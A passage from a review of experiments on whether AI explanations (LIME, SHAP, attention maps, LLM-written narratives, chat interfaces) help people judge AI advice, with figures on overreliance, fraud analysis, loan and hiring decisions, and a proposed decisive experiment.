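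The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, highlights improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes without help and learned to rely on the AI less.

LIME's faults don't fully explain the disappointing result. In another version, a researcher replaced LIME's words with a short, convincing phrase picked from each review. More people called these explanations useful (53 per cent, against 38 per cent for LIME's on the beer reviews), but their decisions were no more accurate.

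Earlier studies had reported that explanations helped, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), for example, asked people to recognise fake hotel reviews. People were right 54.6 per cent of the time alone and 74.0 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 86.3 per cent of the time. If the AI was equally accurate on the reviews they saw, the people it helped must have rejected between 14 and 30 per cent of its right answers, depending on how many wrong ones they caught, and would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

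Lai, Liu and Tan also compared highlights showing a simple linear model's own word weights with highlights from BERT. BERT was the more accurate classifier, but the linear model's explanations were more useful to people. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that people trying to edit such reviews learned more from a linear copy of BERT than from LIME.

### Fraud analysts

Professionals might use explanations better than online workers do. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three fraud analysts reviewing real purchases from an online shop. A collection of decision trees gave each purchase a risk score. The analysts reviewed only purchases with middling scores, since the shop's software approves or declines the rest automatically.

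The analysts first saw only the details of the purchase, then the details and the score, and then the details, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. It came from LIME, from a version of SHAP made for decision trees, or from TreeInterpreter, which also works only on trees. Only LIME fitted a separate local surrogate by perturbing the input.

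With the score alone, the analysts were right 51 per cent of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing, since half the purchases in the sample were fraudulent. Their accuracy was higher with each of the three explanations, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. They were most accurate, at 62 per cent, when they saw neither score nor explanation.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later with the same three analysts and purchases they had not seen before. They thought the artificial half-and-half mix might have distorted the result, because analysts who expect fraud to be rare will approve too many purchases. The new sample had the real fraud rate of 15 per cent, with 500 purchases for each type of screen. The analysts could also pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two new screens showed sham explanations,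 one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. They estimated that blocking a genuine purchase costs the shop 0.8 times its value, since the customer may pay another way or may never return. Approving a fraud costs three times its value. A genuine purchase that goes through is worth four times its value, because the customer is likely to come back. The measure is then

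$$\text{revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\times\text{value of genuine purchases blocked}+3\times\text{value of frauds approved}}{4\times\text{value of all genuine purchases}}$$

The table gives results from both experiments, in per cent.

| Screen | Accuracy, 2021 | Frauds caught, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Genuine purchases blocked, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
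| Purchase details only | 62.0 | 35.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 18.7 | 9.5 |
| With score | 51.0 | 25.0 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6 | 27.0 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7 | 31.1 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 25.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Score and random features | | | 82.7 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 9.7 |

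This time the score improved accuracy, and adding explanations did not reliably improve it further. But accuracy is a poor guide here. LIME's row has the highest accuracy and also the largest loss of revenue, because the analysts approved more purchases of both kinds, legitimate and fraudulent. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were with any of the screens.

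The analysts took an average of 51 seconds per purchase with the score alone and between 58 and 67 with a real explanation. The increase was statistically significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. They also felt surer with explanations, and were certain of 36 per cent of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone. They recognised the sham explanations as poor information, but their decisions were about as good with them as with the real ones.

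The study had only three analysts, and they saw the screens in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the times. Each screen had only about 75 frauds, so the fall in the share caught, from 49 to 39 per cent, could be due to chance. The study therefore gives no evidence of a benefit, but it cannot rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Neither experiment can give separate figures for right and wrong advice, because a middling risk score does not recommend anything. The closest substitutes are the shares of frauds caught and genuine purchases blocked.

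### Right and wrong advice, counted separately

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, did separate the two. They asked 274 people to name the species of bird in 12 photographs, with reference pictures. For each one, people answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12.

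One group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw the bird's important pixels, highlighted by a version of SHAP. This version uses the network's gradients, so it is a feature attribution but not a fitted surrogate like LIME. The third group saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, and the fourth saw those photographs with SHAP's highlighting. The table shows how often people switched to right advice after a wrong first answer and how often they kept a right first answer despite wrong advice, the two rates introduced with Ben's 100 cases.

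| Explanation | Switched to right advice, per cent | Resisted wrong advice, per cent | Accuracy before and after advice, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 88.8 | 59.7 → 66.9 |
| SHAP | 33.1 | 83.7 | 61.4 → 65.5 |
| Similar photographs | 49.0 | 79.3 | 58.1 → 65.4 |
| Both | 50.4 | 72.7 | 57.8 → 63.4 |

People who saw SHAP did slightly worse than the first group on both rates, though chance could explain the differences. The two groups that saw similar photographs were more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. They resisted wrong advice significantly less often than people with no explanation, and took up right advice more often than people with SHAP alone.

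In a second task, people had to work out from an explanation alone which species the AI had suggested. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was of good quality, the groups shown photographs did better than the SHAP group by about 34 percentage points. The photographs made the AI's suggestion easiest to identify but also made people worst at resisting its mistakes, so simulatability would have been a poor basis for choosing an explanation here.

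Real advice is often a number, which people can adjust instead of accepting or rejecting outright. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues gave 218 people six job applicants' CVs and a program's rating of each applicant, then asked them to rate how well each applicant suited a post. The program's ratings matched those of trained judges for three applicants and were 40 per cent too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected each rating. The charts imitated SHAP or LIME displays, but the researchers drew them themselves instead of generating them with either method.

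The researchers designed the charts for the low ratings to reveal the mistake. One chart showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against her, although the CV on the same page showed that the grade was above average. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings than people who did not, and the charts made no reliable difference to how closely people followed the right ones.

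This comparison was exploratory, and only about 40 per cent of the participants had ever helped to choose staff. But the result is worrying because questionnaires would not have revealed it. People with charts rated their understanding of the program higher (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), while their stated trust in it was about the same.

The kind of explanation people see can affect how they rely on AI. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments, one on loans and one on hiring, with 242 people in total. Some people saw SHAP-style scores for the individual case, and others saw a rule or a summary of the model's general behaviour. Everyone also saw how confident the AI was. The table shows the percentage of correct advice that people accepted, calculated from the paper's statistical model.

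| Explanation | AI's confidence low | AI's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or general summary | 49 | 73 |
| Scores for this case | 59 | 81 |

The scores helped people accept correct advice, but confidence mattered more. Some of that difference may be due to the cases, since those that were easy for the AI were probably easier for people too.

When the AI gave wrong advice with low confidence, scores for the case made people less likely to copy the mistake if they do not much enjoy thinking hard, but more likely to if they do. This finding is based on 133 decisions and only just reached statistical significance. The study also had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

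*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) did include such a group. Its 236 participants estimated house prices and, in the last part, chose whether to make each estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. Scores for the importance of each feature did not reliably change how often they chose the AI. People who had seen a different kind of explanation, which gave ranges of values that would have changed the prediction, left significantly more estimates to the AI, except when the researchers hid some facts about the house. People's own estimates tended to be worse than the AI's, so the extra reliance probably helped on average. The researchers call this reliance "demonstrated trust", but the experiment did not count good and bad AI estimates separately, so it is unclear whether people relied on the right ones.

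### Attention highlights for medical experts

Attention maps have much less evidence behind them. For *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) built one into Epistemonikos, a website that doctors use to find medical research. Five medical experts each sorted 200 articles by type of study, such as randomised trial or systematic review. A transformer suggested a type for each article and gave its probability. Depending on the version, the display showed the attention weight of each word in the summary with a coloured background, darker text or a bar under the word, or left the words unmarked.

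After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how much the highlighted words and the stated probability had helped. Average ratings for the highlights peaked at around 3, and many were lower. For systematic reviews, the coloured background scored 2.58 and the bars 1.75. The stated probability averaged above 4 for every type of article.

The experts found the bars the most frustrating of the four versions, at 49 on a scale that is usually scored out of 100, compared with 28 for plain text. The coloured background required the least mental effort of the four, including plain text. People judge the length of a bar more precisely than the strength of a colour, but that precision may be of little use to someone who only wants to find the important words quickly.

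The weights came from the last layer and were averaged over all the heads. Earlier tests found this kind of map to be among the least faithful, and Carvallo and colleagues did not try rollout or weights multiplied by gradients. The experts may have been right to find these highlights unhelpful, but that may not be true of every attention map.

The study measured how helpful participants found the attention maps, not how much they relied on the model. It would also have been a poor test of overreliance because the model made so few mistakes. Its average score in separate tests was 0.97 out of 1, so an expert with 200 articles might have seen only about six mistakes. To test whether attention maps help people reject wrong outputs, researchers would need to include many more mistakes.

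### Pooling the experiments

Single experiments of this size can easily miss a small effect, so researchers have combined them. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled studies of explanations and found that people with an AI's advice and an explanation performed better than people working alone. They found no effect when they compared people who had both with people who had only the advice. Amarasinghe and colleagues drew the same distinction in the case of the anaesthesiologists.

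Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better when the people were better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no reliable difference.

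Both analyses pool overall performance, so an average effect of zero could come from two opposite effects cancelling out, like those on the beer reviews. This would matter most in medicine or the courts, where the few wrong outputs may cause most of the harm.

### Why wrong advice becomes more convincing

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent or open. If so, the content of the explanation hardly matters, which would explain why charts that contradicted the CV still kept people close to the wrong ratings. But their participants did not rate the program as more competent when it came with charts, which counts against the competence part of the suggestion.

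The sham explanations given to the fraud analysts are a more direct test of whether people find an explanation reassuring regardless of its content. LIME made the analysts more confident, but random features left their confidence about where it was with the score alone. Professionals who know which details matter can evidently tell sensible explanations from nonsense, even if this does not change their decisions. Members of the public judging applicants for an insurance job may be less able to do so.

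The content may also persuade people because it is one-sided. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. If the AI says "positive" and highlights the opening sentence, a reader in a hurry may stop there. They tried highlighting the best evidence for both labels, in two colours. In a pilot study with 50 people in each group, this made people less likely to follow wrong advice than one-sided highlights did, but people also benefited less when the AI was right.

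LIME's plus and minus scores already allow a two-sided display, but attention weights, which have no sign, do not.

### The effort of checking

People may also accept wrong advice when the possible loss seems too small to justify the effort of checking. According to Casolin and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people make this trade-off and supported the idea with five experiments. Explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to understand, and people used them more when a right answer earned more money.

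The incentive to check the AI's answers can be weak, as it was in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Workers earned five cents for each right answer, so finding all eight of the AI's mistakes was worth 40 cents, plus a bonus of up to a dollar. Finding them meant reading 50 reviews carefully. In a sample of written comments, 138 people mentioned using the explanations. Only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they used the highlights to read faster.

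On this account, an explanation helps only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If an AI proposes a way out of a maze and draws the route, anyone can see whether the line hits a wall. A list of LIME scores may show a loan officer that income counted for the applicant and debt against, but she still has to work out whether the applicant will repay.

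Highlighted snow is a good reason not to deploy the wolf classifier, but it likewise doesn't show whether the animal in this picture is a wolf, because the classifier can give the right label for a bad reason. This may be why surrogates did well in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, where people judged whole classifiers, but have helped much less when people judge one output at a time. ContextCite's highlighted sentences are closer to the maze, since a reader can check a statement against its source.

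But being able to check is not enough. Participants in Hunsicker and colleagues' study had the CV and the chart on one page and only needed to compare them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to reduce overreliance is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such designs, which they called cognitive forcing, with 199 people. In one, people made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a developer who relied on user ratings would have rejected the most effective designs. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard.

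The result fits Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, in which the harm from a visible formula disappeared when people first priced each apartment themselves. Answering first does not always work so well. Everyone in the bird experiment did so, and many of them still abandoned right answers after seeing similar photographs. Bansal and colleagues also point out that an AI cannot save users time if it waits for their answers. Saving time was the clearest benefit that the fraud analysts got from their score.

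### Showing how sure the model is

Bansal and colleagues found nothing that reliably beat a simpler display, which tells people how likely the AI is to be right. In their beer review task, the AI was right on 24 of 25 reviews in the half where it was more confident, and on 18 of 25 in the other half. Someone who accepted all its answers in the more confident half and judged the other half without the AI, with the usual accuracy of 82 per cent, would get 89 per cent right overall. People who were shown the AI's confidence also got 89 per cent right.

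Showing a confidence score helps only if the score is accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their network's initially misleading scores using examples with known answers.

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, studied a display that shows uncertainty over a whole data set. It draws each image as a point on a map, marks where the model is unsure or easy to fool, and shows a few examples. In one task, people compared two programs that read handwritten digits and had equal test accuracy. One program was unsure about badly written digits, as it should be, and the other about clear ones. This is a good test of whether trust is warranted, because people could not tell the programs apart by their accuracy. However, the researchers recorded ratings of trust and satisfaction, not whether people accepted particular outputs.

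Bansal and colleagues also combined confidence with explanations. Their "adaptive" display highlighted evidence for both labels when the AI was less confident than usual, and only evidence for the AI's answer otherwise. People agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain reviews, but their final accuracy did not improve. Disagreeing with a doubtful answer helps only if the person can find the right one. On the one review that the AI got wrong with high confidence, the display showed people a high confidence figure and highlighted only evidence for the wrong answer.

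## Does putting the display into words help?

A loan applicant who sees that one feature has a SHAP value of +0.135 is unlikely to know what the number means or whether it is large. Developers therefore use language models to explain SHAP values in ordinary sentences. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives an example from a German credit data set. A Claude model wrote that the length of the requested loan had counted most against the applicant, at 48 months compared with about 18 for approved applicants, while the credit history had helped. This explanation is much easier to read than a bar chart, but it adds a step between the user and the model.

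### From prediction to text

Errors can enter at three steps. The target model makes a prediction, such as a 70 per cent credit risk, which may be wrong. SHAP then scores the features, and its scores can mislead people even when the software works as intended. A language model then receives the largest SHAP values and the applicant's details, or only a picture of the chart, and may describe them wrongly.

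*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes a text about a student that contains three mistakes of this last kind. The language model wrote 5 instead of 4 for how often the student went out, reversed the direction of weekend drinking's effect on the prediction, and swapped the importance of going out and past failures.

Software can catch such mistakes. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a method in which a second language model extracts the claims from the text, and a program compares each feature's rank, sign and value with the SHAP table. He and Martens add a step in which the first language model gets the list of mistakes back and tries again. With the best of the five language models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of texts with mistakes by 90 per cent.

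These researchers call a text faithful if it agrees with the SHAP table. As He and Martens acknowledge, this assumes the table is faithful to the target model. The check covers only ranks, signs and values. SHAP doesn't show why a long loan counted against the applicant, so any reason in the text comes from the language model's general knowledge. An applicant who reads that her loan was far longer than average will probably conclude that a shorter one would have helped, but SHAP values cannot establish that.

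The mistakes may also affect some people more than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, for 100 people from each of four data sets. Certain feature values prompted plausible but false statements, so social groups in which these values were more common got less accurate explanations. When the prompt disclosed characteristics such as sex or race, the language models gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively, although the prediction models had not used this information. A more accurate language model removed the first problem, and withholding the characteristics mostly removed the second.

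### People feel that they understand more

The best evidence for such texts comes from *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write the texts from pictures of seven displays, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heat map, and some background on each model. The scenarios ranged from heart-attack risk to demand for rental bikes. The 128 participants saw all seven displays both with and without the text, in random order. Each time, they rated their understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5.

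The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61, and perceived trust by 0.26 points, from 3.76. Understanding rose in all seven scenarios. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, which is consistent with the text helping those who could not read the charts. An earlier run with 63 people and texts written by GPT-4o gave similar results.

The increase in trust is less certain than the increase in understanding. Everyone saw each display twice, so people could guess that the researchers expected the text to help. In the first half of the experiment, when each person had seen only one version, the two groups still differed by 0.35 points in understanding, but by only 0.10 in trust (95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to +0.32).

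Many participants may not have read the texts in full. The text about a defective circuit board has about 200 words, which would take most people most of a minute to read. The median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including the time spent giving ratings. Yet perceived understanding rose more in this scenario than in any other, by 0.53 points. In the earlier run, people spent about twice as long on pages with text as on pages without it, so the quick reading may not be typical.

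Truss and colleagues did not measure whether the extra trust was deserved. Participants did not have to answer factual questions about the charts, find a wrong prediction or decide whether to follow the model. The researchers also did not compare good models with bad ones, which Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' test of warranted trust requires. If the text also raised trust in a broken model by 0.26 points, it would make that model more dangerous.

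The prompt may also have encouraged reassuring texts, because it asked the language model to end by explaining how the display helps users. The circuit-board text, for example, ended with figures showing that heat maps had made inspectors more accurate. But the gains were almost as large when the researchers left out the three scenarios whose texts contained performance figures. They accept that the texts may have produced either real understanding or an illusion of it, and recommend that developers of high-stakes systems also test comprehension, error detection and reliance.

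### Language models do not judge better

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested readers' performance instead of collecting ratings, but its readers were language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote texts describing the SHAP values for forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, which a collection of decision trees had produced. The same two models then acted as the readers, with instructions to respond like somebody who knew little about statistics, and made 2,730 judgments about the forecasts.

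The table shows the percentage of correct judgments in the five experiments. In the fourth, the texts accompanied only the worked examples, not the forecast to be judged.

| Task | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| The same task, in the experiment with a control text | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Predict how the forecast changes if inputs change | 53.3 | 57.9 |
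| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise a normal input as reliable | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Recognise an altered input as unreliable | 30.0 | 15.0 |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically reliable, but this is weak evidence that the texts are useless, because the margins of error are wide and some of the tasks gave the judges little chance of doing well. For the first two rows, the judges chose among four sizes of error, and 29 of the 60 forecasts had a "medium" error. Always answering "medium" would have been right 48.3 per cent of the time, better than the judges did with or without the text. SHAP values show how the model reached its forecast, not how far the forecast will be from the truth, so even a perfect description of them might not help with this task.

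### Text about the wrong week

The second experiment included, as a control, a text written for a different week. If readers become more confident after reading an explanation that does not apply to the case they are judging, its specific content cannot be the reason. The judges rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Judge | No text | Text for this week | Text for another week |
|---|---|---|---|
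| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |
| Average | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

Accuracy was 45.8 per cent with the control text, about the same as in the other two conditions. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence whatever its content. The figures support this only loosely. The increase with the control text just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the two judges reacted differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose three times as much with the right text as with the control text, while GPT-4o's rose only with the control text.

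The control text also contained advice, because the prompt had asked how much confidence to place in each forecast. A text written for another week could therefore still reassure readers about this one. In the published example, GPT-4o wrote, "You can reasonably trust the prediction." The forecast was 175 kilowatt-hours, but the household used 208.

### Unusual inputs

In the last and most worrying experiment, the researchers replaced the household's recent electricity use with extreme values, around 50 kilowatt-hours a week or less in the cold months and up to about 330 in the warm ones, compared with an average of about 177. They reran the forecasting model and SHAP on these inputs and had the language models describe the results. A careful reader should have noticed that the inputs were strange and distrusted the forecast.

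The judges called 30 per cent of these forecasts unreliable without the text and 15 per cent with it. Most of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, whose figure fell from 55 to 29 per cent, while GPT-4o's fell from 5 per cent to less than 1. The text also made the judges slightly more likely to accept forecasts from normal inputs, so it moved them towards "reliable" in both cases. LIME's highlights had a similar effect in the beer-review experiment, where they made people accept more of both the right and the wrong advice.

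Even a text that describes the SHAP values correctly can cause this problem, because the values show how the model used the strange inputs but not whether it should have used them. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text. The language models that wrote the texts could have added such a warning, but the prompt contained neither a request for one nor a description of a normal week.

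It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people. A language model can already read a list of SHAP values, so a text that repeats them adds little. The intended reader cannot read the list and might gain much more. People might also be easier to reassure, as Lukassen and colleagues suspect but did not test. In an experiment with about 200 people in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations made no reliable difference to how confident participants were in their decisions. Those explanations may not have been descriptions of charts, but the result is a reason not to assume that people react as the two judges did.

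### Talking to the explanation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared explanations in a dashboard with explanations in a chat, in an experiment at Delft University of Technology. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat, which in one version also asked them to reconsider their own reasons. The last group could freely question a chat assistant based on GPT-4.

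| Display | Switched to right advice, per cent | Resisted wrong advice, per cent | Final accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35 | 57 | 62 |
| Dashboard | 50 | 29 | 65 |
| Scripted chat | 60 | 23 | 67 |
| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 52 | 26 | 64 |
| GPT-4 chat | 48 | 11 | 63 |

All four groups with explanations resisted wrong advice significantly less often than the group without them, and the GPT-4 group also resisted it less often than the dashboard group. Final accuracy did not reliably differ. Each person probably saw only about three wrong recommendations, so each individual's rate is a rough estimate, but the differences between groups are large.

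People with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice. The paper's abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with the chat than with the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference between them. The GPT-4 group did worst on the only objective measure of understanding, which compared the three features people named as most important with SHAP's ranking. This measure is imperfect because people named the features behind their own decisions and may have had good reasons to disagree with the AI. The GPT-4 chat was the most fluent display, but it did not lead to better decisions either.

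### An experiment that could decide

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A text can make people feel that they understand a chart, as in Truss and colleagues' study, without helping them recognise a wrong prediction. The Delft group found both higher ratings and more overreliance among people who had a dashboard or a scripted chat. A hopeful interpretation is that clear descriptions would help people who cannot read charts, but the experiments so far have used the wrong readers or tasks. It may also be, more sceptically, that fluent text reassures people whether or not the model is reliable.

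To find out which is right, researchers could recruit people who cannot read a SHAP chart and have them accept or reject a model's advice on loans. One group would see only the advice. A second would also see the chart, a third would see the advice, the chart and the text written for it, and a fourth would see the advice, the chart and a text written for another applicant. Half the advice would be wrong, and some applications would be unlike any in the training data. The table gives invented percentages of advice accepted under each reading.

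| Display | Hopeful: right advice | Hopeful: wrong advice | Sceptical: right advice | Sceptical: wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Chart with its own text | 80 | 35 | 80 | 60 |
| Chart with another applicant's text | 65 | 45 | 80 | 60 |

Trust ratings could rise by the same amount whether people use the text's content or respond only to its fluent prose. Showing the wrong text would help distinguish the two, because people who use the content should notice that it doesn't fit the applicant, while people who respond only to fluency should find it as convincing as the right one. Factual questions about the chart would show whether people had learned to read it, and repeating the experiment with a worse model would show whether their trust depended on the model's quality. The researchers should report results for unusual applications separately, because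 a text that helps with ordinary applications but hides the unusual ones could still look good on average.
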